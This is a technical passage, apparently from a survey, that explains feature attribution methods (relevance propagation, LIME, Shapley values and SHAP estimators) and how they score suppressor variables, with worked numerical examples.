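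Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network trained on artificial DNA sequences. One of its tasks was to detect whether two short patterns both occurred. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns even though the network needed both. Using RevealCancel in the network's last stage corrected this. In an experiment with handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in such data.

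DeepSHAP is DeepLIFT's counterpart to expected gradients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as averaging DeepLIFT scores over many references.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output itself, without a baseline. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its value. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Under the basic rule, unit j passes this amount to unit i:

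R(i←j) = (x_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j, where z_j = Σ_i x_i × w_ij + b_j

Here x_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j, b_j is the constant bias that unit j adds, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. The relevance of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives.

Take a network with two features, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) = 4

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1

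output = 2h₁ − 3h₂ = 8 − 3 = 5

The output unit has a relevance of 5. Since h₁ contributed 8 and h₂ contributed −3, they receive 8/5 × 5 = 8 and −3/5 × 5 = −3. The features x₁ and x₂ each contributed 2 to h₁, so each receives half of its relevance, or 4. For h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, for a total of 1, so x₁ receives 2/1 × (−3) = −6 and x₂ receives −1/1 × (−3) = 3. The relevance of x₁ is then 4 − 6 = −2 and that of x₂ is 4 + 3 = 7, which add up to the output of 5.

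The contributions to h₂ nearly cancel, which is why a unit with a relevance of −3 can pass back −6. As z_j approaches zero, the amounts can grow without limit. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to z_j when z_j is positive and subtracting it when z_j is negative. With ε = 1, which is large enough to make the effect visible, x₁ gets 0.17 and x₂ gets 3.92. The score of x₁ changes sign, and the sum is 4.08 instead of 5 because the stabilizer absorbs the rest. Bach and colleagues also give a rule that limits the amounts without this loss by dividing relevance separately among positive and negative contributions.

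The scores of −2 and 7 are the same as gradient times input, because the derivatives of the output are −1 for x₁ and 7 for x₂, and the features are 2 and 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree, apart from the effect of ε, if all the nonlinear units are rectifiers. The basic rule in effect replaces each unit's derivative with its output divided by its input. For a rectifier, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as its slope. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same result in a different way.

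For other units the ratio can be far from the slope. A sigmoid, whose output is always between 0 and 1, has a slope of about 0.25 at an input of 0.01, but its output divided by its input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave meaningless maps for networks with such units, with the scores concentrated on a few features.

Because of this equivalence, the basic rule also has the saturation problem. In the saturating function at x = 2, the rectifier is off and passes nothing back, so the feature scores 0 and the bias of 1 in the output unit receives the whole output. The feature scores therefore add up to the output only if biases take no share.

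Sundararajan and colleagues list layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that violate implementation invariance, but whether it does depends on how the version used treats biases. The basic rule gives scores of 3 and −1 for both A and B. If z_j excludes the bias, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for A but 2 and −1 for B.

Much of the disagreement between these methods disappears in networks without biases. Montavon and colleagues point out that in a bias-free network of rectifiers, points near the origin on the line to the input have the same gradient as the input. The gradient is therefore constant along the path that integrated gradients follows from a zero baseline. In such a network, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and the basic relevance rule all give the same map.

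### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left the choice of relevance rule largely to judgment. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive the rules from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by a linear one. They choose a root point x̃, where the function is zero, and score each feature by

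R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root point would be the input photograph with only the building blurred. Such points are hard to find for a whole network, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each unit and passes the relevance back layer by layer.

The scores depend on the root point. Take a single unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Its value is 2, and it has many roots:

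| Root point | Resulting rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the origin | Basic rule | 3 | −1 |
| (2, 2), the nearest root | w² rule | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), found by lowering x₁ alone | z⁺ rule | 2 | 0 |

The scores in each row add up to 2, but the score for x₂ can be negative, positive or zero. The 2015 paper chooses a rule based on the values that a unit's inputs can take. It uses the w² rule if the inputs can be any number and the z⁺ rule if they cannot be negative, as after a rectifier. It uses a third rule for pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value. All three rules give only positive scores, so using them assumes that the input contains no evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues found this assumption did not hold for the tasks they studied.

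Sixt and Landgraf object that deep Taylor decomposition constrains the result too little. If the root points stay the same when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient times input. If the root points may change with the input, a user can choose them to justify any map. Taylor's theorem also requires the root point to lie in the region around the input where the gradient is constant. In a small network, they found many root points outside this region. Advocates of layer-wise relevance propagation had cited its theoretical foundation as a reason to trust it, but Sixt and Landgraf advise against relying on that argument.

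### Many maps with the same sum

Completeness is a single equation, so many different maps can satisfy it when there are many features to score. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this in the 2015 paper with two useless methods. One spreads the output evenly over all the pixels of every image, and the other gives it all to the first pixel. Both satisfy conservation, and neither produces a negative score when the output is positive. Bach and colleagues had already warned that conservation alone does not guarantee that a map is unique or meaningful.

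For the bank's applicant, completeness would allow splitting the 15-point difference into 5 points each for income, missed payments and savings. A further axiom requires features with no effect on the output to score 0, which excludes this split because savings have no effect. The axiom does not determine which of the black, grey and white baselines to use, because both pixels affect the output in that example.

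Two different models can also produce the same attribution map. The product x₁ × x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both equal 1 when both features are 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 in both models, although in the product neither feature has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods in general cannot accurately capture conflicts between features.

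The scores can also add up correctly when a feature carries no information about the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a target that is either −1 or 1, a feature x₁ that is the target plus noise, and a feature x₂ that is the noise alone. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the target perfectly. If the target is 1 and the noise is 2, the features are 3 and 2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the basic relevance rule all give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. These scores add up to the output of 1, but x₂, a suppressor, is independent of the target.

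## Methods that remove or replace features

Removal methods change part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need neither the derivatives that integrated gradients uses nor the access to layers that layer-wise relevance propagation requires, so they also work for decision trees and for models that users can query but not inspect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*. Three choices define each one: what replaces a missing feature, which quantity the user measures (such as the output or the error), and how the measurements become one score per feature.

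### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records the change in the output:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion when they slid a grey patch across photographs. For the bank's linear model, occlusion gives the same contributions as before. The results are less satisfactory when features interact, as they do in two small models, OR and AND. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two features is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. For each model, both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline.

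In the OR model, both features score 0 because either one alone keeps the output at 1, as in the earlier model that capped x₁ + x₂ at 1. Similarly, if a network can recognise a dog from either ear, covering one ear may change almost nothing. In the AND model, blanking either feature lowers the output to 0, so both score 1. These scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. Occlusion therefore gives too little credit to features that can replace each other and double-counts the credit for features that only work together.

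### Random and learned masks

One remedy is to remove several features at once, in many combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply an image by random masks that keep some regions and darken others. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that keep it:

score of pixel i = average of f(masked image) over masks that keep pixel i

If the masks keep each feature half the time, each feature scores 1 in the OR model, because the output is 1 whenever either feature remains. In the AND model, each scores 0.5. An extra feature with no effect on the OR model would score 0.75, the average output over all masks, so the scores are not shares of the output, and the map shows only which pixels score higher than others.

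To make each mask for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They don't darken pixels independently because slight changes to scattered pixels can cause large swings in a network's output, and because there would be too many possible masks. In one photograph of several sheep, a standard network also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

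Other methods search for a single mask. Covert and colleagues distinguish searches for a region whose removal makes the score low, as in Meaningful Perturbations, from searches for a region that keeps the score high on its own. Methods that learn a mask by backpropagation need access to the network's internals, which RISE does not need. In the OR model, keeping either feature preserves the output, so two masks are equally good, and a map of one leaves out the other feature.

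### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for masked inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed in four steps:

1. They simplify the input by dividing an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) or a text into words. A mask z then records each part as present (1) or absent (0).
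2. They draw random masks, grey out the absent superpixels or delete the absent words, and run the model on each altered input.
3. They give each altered input a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. They fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i × z_i to the outputs. The weight w_i is the score of part i.

The fit minimizes this loss:

loss = Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered input. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The term Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the number of parts with nonzero weights, so a person can read the result.

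The choice of σ can change the scores considerably. For the OR and AND models, LIME can use all four masks, and the penalty is unnecessary. If all masks have equal weight, each feature scores 0.5 in both models. If each missing feature halves a mask's weight, each feature scores 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model. With a very small σ, the scores approach those from occlusion, 0 for OR and 1 for AND, because the original input and the inputs that lack one feature then determine the fit.

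Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that was 94 percent accurate at separating newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. The researchers confirmed the problem with word counts. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

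Step 1 limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. Users can check for this by measuring its error on the sampled masks.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are features. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S, called a coalition, are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added to the coalition, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

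In the OR model, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second has no effect. In the AND model, only the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both models.

Grouping the orders by the features that come before feature i gives the usual formula, where d is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over all coalitions without i:

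φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i.

| Method | Score of each feature in OR | Score of each feature in AND |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| RISE, keeping each feature half of the time | 1 | 0.5 |
| LIME, halving the weight for each missing feature | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

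Only the Shapley values add up to the output difference in both models. But they are the same for both models, so a user cannot tell from them whether either feature alone would be enough or both are necessary. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, that also scores groups of features.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms:

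- Completeness: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores 0.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

The proof uses AND models. For an AND of three features, the dummy axiom gives every other feature 0, and symmetry and completeness give the three features 1/3 each. Any value function that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of ANDs, so linearity determines its scores. For example, the OR of x₁ and x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − AND(x₁, x₂), so each feature gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

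### SHAP and the consistency axiom

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's predictions. They justified it with a different axiom, consistency, which compares two models. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. In symbols, with v for the old model and v′ for the new one:

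if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φ_i(v′) ≥ φ_i(v)

If an attribution method doesn't guarantee consistency, income's score could go down when developers make a model rely more on income. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) identifies this failure in the Saabas method, an earlier way to explain individual predictions of models that combine many decision trees.

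Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy consistency, completeness and missingness, which requires a score of 0 for features absent from the original input. They considered symmetry redundant because they thought it followed from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that removes features in a fixed order and scores each one by the resulting drop in output. This method satisfies all three axioms but not symmetry. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 3 with both, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 2 and removing the second lowers it by another 1, so the features get different scores although they play identical roles.

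Shapley values give each feature 1.5. Van Batenburg proves that Shapley values are the only solution when symmetry is added as an axiom. This correction doesn't change any SHAP score, but it means the argument for SHAP depends on symmetry as well as consistency. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still states the theorem without symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's judgments. In one story, three men earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn 5 dollars. Shapley values divide this into 3, 2 and 0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to split the money, and asked 30 others to divide a sickness score between two symptoms. The most common answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods. This supports Shapley values as a way to share credit in very simple cases, where everyone understands the whole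 model.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values with LIME's regression. It drops the penalty and replaces the proximity weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features disappear, whereas Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty masks as much weight as nearly full ones. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, likewise write the two methods as one regression with different weights and penalties.

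For the empty and full masks, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The linear model must therefore match v exactly for these two masks, which guarantees completeness. In the OR model, this means the two scores must add up to 1. The two remaining masks have equal weights and equal outputs, so each feature gets 0.5. If the regression includes every mask, its solution equals the Shapley values for any model.

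### Filling in missing features

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so these methods have to replace the missing features with something else. Using a single baseline may create an input unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain background, which the network may classify as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it does not fully remove a small region, because a good classifier can often reconstruct the missing details from what is left.

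For tables, users commonly average the model's output over many possible replacements. The marginal value function draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the whole dataset

The conditional value function draws only values that fit the known features:

v(S) = average of f(X) among cases where X_S = x_S

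The two agree when all features are independent. When features are related, each has a cost.

The marginal value function evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Suppose two binary features are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the data. One model computes AND. A second model gives the same outputs except at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it outputs 10. That combination never occurs, so the models agree on all real data. For an input with both features at 1, marginal Shapley values give each feature 0.25 in the first model, but give 2.75 to x₁ and −2.25 to x₂ in the second. The difference comes entirely from the second model's output on that one combination, and training does little to control outputs on inputs that never occur.

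The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs and gives each feature a score of 0.25 in both models. But it would also give x₂ 0.25 in a third model that outputs x₁ and never uses x₂, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

The same happens to savings in the bank's model, where they have a weight of zero. Suppose that borrowers earn 40,000 euros on average and that those with 30,000 euros in savings earn 80,000 on average. Missed payments are unrelated to both, so only the term 0.5 × income matters here. For the applicant who earns 90,000 euros and has 30,000 in savings, the conditional values are:

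- 20 if neither feature is known (0.5 × 40)
- 40 if only savings are known (0.5 × 80)
- 45 if income is known, with or without savings (0.5 × 90)

Savings add 20 points if they join first and nothing if they join second, so their Shapley value is 10 points. Income's is 15. With the marginal value function, savings get 0 and income gets 25. The dummy axiom allows savings to score 10 because it gives zero only to features that never change the value function, and savings do change the conditional one.

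Researchers disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal version. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version, arguing that only it is consistent with the usual axioms of probability. Wilming and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues (2020), who found conditional expectations flawed for this purpose and promoted the marginal version. The right choice may depend on what the user wants to learn. The conditional version is harder to compute, because a dataset may contain few or no borrowers who match an applicant on several features. Some methods use a generative model to produce suitable replacements, but this introduces that model's errors.

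A map labeled "SHAP" may use either the marginal or the conditional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. Kernel SHAP therefore uses the marginal version by default. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for tree models, offers the marginal version and an approximation of the conditional one that follows the splits in the trees. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP's two options give different scores whenever features are correlated.

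### Computational cost

The bank's three features form 8 coalitions, and each additional feature doubles the number, so 20 features form more than a million. If every marginal value is an average over 100 past borrowers, 20 features require over 100 million model runs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. TreeSHAP is an exception because it uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

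For other models, software usually samples. Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features and averages the changes. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. LIME also samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a model with 1,000 trees, while explaining one prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes.

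Because the masks are random, two runs on the same input can give different scores and even different rankings. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. When Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times for two decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier Shapley sampling to reach the same accuracy, and LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values. More samples make LIME's scores steadier but do not turn them into Shapley values, because LIME weights the samples differently.

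### Newer estimators

*Shapley Values* (2025) shows that when the features' effects simply add up, Kernel SHAP is exact once the sampled masks differ enough to determine every score. Kernel SHAP's sampling error therefore comes from interactions between features.

Paired sampling reduces this error by using each mask together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the first one removes. Feature orders can similarly be paired with their reverses. In the OR model, a single order gives one feature 1 and the other 0, but averaging it with the reverse order gives each the correct 0.5. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the Kernel SHAP regression so that the fitted model can represent interactions. It proves that paired Kernel SHAP is equivalent to the version with products of two features, which explains why pairing helps. In its experiments, PolySHAP was more accurate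 than Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling.

The older estimators remain competitive. *PolySHAP* cites a 2025 benchmark by Witter and colleagues in which Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling were among the four most accurate estimators. The other two were LeverageSHAP, which changes how Kernel SHAP samples its masks, and RegressionMSR, which the benchmark used with tree-based approximations. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) avoids drawing the same coalition twice and estimates each score's uncertainty, but its accuracy is similar to that of an improved Kernel SHAP in an existing software package. Because it keeps the method for estimating v(S) fixed, its uncertainty estimates cover the choice of coalitions but not errors in v(S), and they cannot show that a score depends on impossible inputs.

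## Suppressor features and the scores each method gives them

Estimating a score more accurately does not change what it measures. Most of the methods described so far give suppressors nonzero scores because a model that uses a suppressor to cancel noise depends on it.

### How a suppressor improves a prediction

The model x₁ − x₂ has weights 1 and −1, where x₁ is the target z plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The two features therefore look equally important, although x₂ alone predicts z no better than guessing.

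Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy person's pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. A healthy 70-year-old and a sick 30-year-old then both have a reading of 135. Subtracting half the age leaves 100 for the healthy person and 120 for the sick one, so a model given both age and blood pressure can tell them apart. If the disease is equally common at every age, age alone cannot predict who is sick.

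In photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the thing to be recognised could be suppressors. A network might, for instance, use the brightness of the background to correct for the effect of shade on an animal's colour.

### From psychological tests to brain recordings

Statisticians knew about suppressors long before saliency maps existed. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea to Mendershausen, who wrote about "clearing variates" in 1939, and to Horst, who introduced the term "suppression variables" in 1941. The classic example comes from pilot selection in the Second World War. Tests of technical ability predicted flying skill, and adding a test of verbal ability improved the prediction, even though verbal ability was not correlated with flying skill. The usual explanation is that a written test of technical ability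 also partly measures reading ability, and the verbal score can be used to subtract that part.

Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, summarise Horst's definition in three conditions. A suppressor has no correlation with the target, it is correlated with the other feature, and it increases the share of the target's variance that the model explains. Statisticians call this share R². For a linear model with one informative feature and one suppressor, the standard regression formula reduces to

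R² = r₁² / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation of the informative feature with the target and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two features. If both are 0.6, adding the suppressor raises R² from 0.36 to 0.56. When all variables have a standard deviation of 1, the weight of the informative feature rises from 0.6 to 0.94, and the suppressor gets a weight of −0.56.

Later authors widened the term. In 1974, Conger defined a suppressor as a variable that increases the weights of other features, whatever its own weight. This definition also covers features correlated with the target. In negative suppression, which Lubin had described in 1957, a feature has a positive correlation with the target but a negative weight in the model. In reciprocal suppression, two features correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other, and each increases the other's weight. Friedman and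 Wall's graphs show how R² and the weights change with the correlation between two features, and Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) explain that different regions of the graphs correspond to different authors' definitions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that some of these definitions contradict each other. Studies of attribution methods mostly use examples of Horst's kind of suppressor.

In real data, a suppressor's correlation with the target is seldom exactly zero. Pandey and Elliott describe a study by Walker of administrators' salaries at educational institutions, in which level of education had a correlation of about 0.01 with salary. But adding level of education to the model raised R² from 0.22 to 0.36 at private institutions, and only from 0.26 to 0.28 at public ones. Pandey and Elliott believe that suppressors are more common than researchers recognise, partly because many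 researchers discard features uncorrelated with the target before they fit a model.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to the interpretation of machine-learning models. In its first example, one channel of a brain recording mixes a brain signal with the heartbeat, and a second channel contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first and gives both equally large weights. A surgeon who used those weights to locate the signal might cut in the wrong place. The researchers say that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

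Another of their examples concerns time instead of place. To detect the brain's response to a stimulus, a classifier may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier period then has a large weight, even though the brain could not yet have responded.

### Noise that is only partly shared

Two features rarely contain exactly the same noise. Wilming and colleagues therefore studied a more general model in their 2023 paper:

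x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are independent of z and normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c.

To find the best weights, subtract some multiple k of x₂ from x₁. The result is z plus the remaining noise, η₁ − kη₂, which has a variance of

s₁² − 2k × c × s₁ × s₂ + k² × s₂²

The variance of the remaining noise is smallest when k = c × s₁/s₂, where it equals s₁²(1 − c²). The best weights are therefore proportional to 1 and −c × s₁/s₂. If the two noise terms are uncorrelated, k is 0 and the model ignores x₂.

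One of the paper's cases has s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. The value of k is then about 1.012. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives

f(x) = 0.703 × x₁ − 0.711 × x₂

The model predicts 1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The best possible accuracy is 86.8 percent with x₁ alone and 96.9 percent with both features, so adding x₂ prevents about three quarters of the errors.

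This choice of k also makes the remaining noise independent of x₂. The output is therefore statistically independent of x₂, even though changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed would change the output.

### The score of the suppressor, method by method

One example input has x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, which could come from z = 1 with noise of 0.5 in both features. The output is 0.699, so the model correctly predicts 1. The table gives each method's scores for this input, except for permutation importance, which scores the features over the whole dataset.

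| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Reason for the score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.703 | −0.711 | The gradient of a linear model is its weights |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.054 | −0.356 | Weight times difference from the baseline |
| LIME, sampling nearby points | 0.703 | −0.711 | The fitted linear model copies the original one |
| Marginal SHAP | 1.054 | −0.356 | Weight times difference from the average |
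| Conditional SHAP | 0.754 | −0.055 | x₂ corrects the output expected from x₁ |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 | Shuffling x₂ leaves the noise in x₁ uncancelled |
| Counterfactual: change needed | −0.491 | +0.497 | Raising x₂ lowers the output |

The gradient and LIME give these scores for nearly the same reason. Without a penalty on the number of features, LIME's best linear approximation of a linear model is the model itself. If LIME instead switches features on and off with a baseline of zero, it gives 1.054 and −0.356, the same scores as integrated gradients.

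Wilming and colleagues give a different formula for integrated gradients, which contains the squares of the feature and the baseline. That formula cannot be right for a linear model, because the gradient is constant along the path and each score is therefore the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. Their conclusion still holds, because x₂ gets a nonzero score whenever it differs from its baseline. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero, gradient times input, and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation also give −0.356 here.

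Marginal SHAP agrees with integrated gradients because both features have a mean of zero. It also ignores the correlation between them. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies, has the same limitation. For x₂, the plot is a line with a slope of −0.711.

Conditional SHAP does take the correlation into account. If neither feature is known, the expected output is 0. If only x₂ is known, it is still 0, because the output is independent of x₂. If only x₁ is known, its value of 1.5 suggests that the target is 1 and that some noise is present, which makes the expected value of x₂ about 0.345 and the expected output 0.809. With both features known, the output is 0.699. So x₂ adds nothing if it joins first and −0.110 if it joins second, and its Shapley value is half of that. In general,

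score of x₂ = ½ × w₂ × (x₂ − expected value of x₂ given x₁)

where w₂ is the weight of x₂. This score depends on x₁ too. If x₂ were 0 and x₁ still 1.5, marginal SHAP would give x₂ a score of 0, but conditional SHAP would give it 0.12.

Shapley values can also divide R², rather than a single output, among the features. In this example, R² is 0.56 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 0.78 for a linear model with both, so x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.11. This requires a separate model for each set of features. Wilming and colleagues found that a common shortcut, which reuses the full model's weights for every set, gives the suppressor 0.

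Permutation importance, which Breiman proposed in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the examples in a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.74, so its score is 0.51. Accuracy falls to 80.9 percent, below the 86.8 percent that x₁ could reach alone, because the model now subtracts noise that belongs to a different example. In the medical case, shuffling would make the model correct each patient's blood pressure for another patient's age. Raskutti and colleagues class permutation importance with the methods that measure functional sensitivity. Unlike a gradient, it uses the true targets, but only to measure the model's error, which rises when a suppressor the model depends on is shuffled.

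A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would reverse the model's decision. Here the nearest point where the output reaches zero is x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = 1.00, so the suppressor has to change slightly more than the informative feature. In the medical model, the explanation for a sick patient might be that she would get a healthy result if she were older and her blood pressure were a little lower, even though getting older would not cure her.

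### Why ranking the features does not help

Keeping only the features with the highest scores may not remove suppressors, because cancelling the noise sometimes requires a large weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in x₁ and an average of 0 in x₂. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, with a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier computes x₁ + 2x₂, which gives the suppressor x₂ twice the weight of the informative feature x₁. In their simulated data, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the combination.

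The weight of x₂ is positive here because the noise in the two features is negatively correlated. Users therefore cannot recognise a suppressor by a negative weight either, although Horst expected suppressors to generally have negative weights.

The problem is partly due to the features' units, which also affected the ranking in the bank's model. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation removes this effect. After this scaling, if there is only one informative feature and one suppressor, the informative feature always has the larger weight.

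Even this safeguard fails with more features. The earlier example can be extended with a third feature, x₃, which is the target plus independent noise with a variance of 4. A model could reach 69 percent accuracy with x₃ alone, compared with 50 percent for x₂ alone. But after the features are scaled to the same standard deviation, the weight of x₂ in the best model is more than four times as large as that of x₃. A user who kept the top two features would therefore keep the suppressor, x₂, and discard x₃, which is informative. Permutation importance ranks the three features in the same order.

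Forcing most of a model's weights to zero does not solve the problem either. Such a model is easier to inspect because it uses fewer features, but Haufe and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that those features may still include suppressors. Training favors keeping a suppressor whenever removing it would make the model much less accurate.

### Suppressors and confounders

In the diagram that Wilming and colleagues use, the suppressor and the target both influence the informative feature, which makes that feature a collider (a variable with two causes). For example, age (the suppressor) and disease (the target) both influence blood pressure. The suppressor has no influence on the target in this diagram, unlike a confounder, which influences both the target and another feature.

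What developers should do about a highlighted feature depends on whether it is a confounder or a suppressor. A confounder such as a watermark may be missing from new data, so developers have good reason to remove it. Removing age, a suppressor, from the blood pressure model would only make the diagnoses less accurate. A suppressor can also cause errors on new data, for example if the model meets patients whose blood pressure rises with age at a different rate. In that case the model corrects for age by the wrong amount, but it hasn't learned a false link between age and the disease.

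*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex affects the output might wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease, or even helps cause it.

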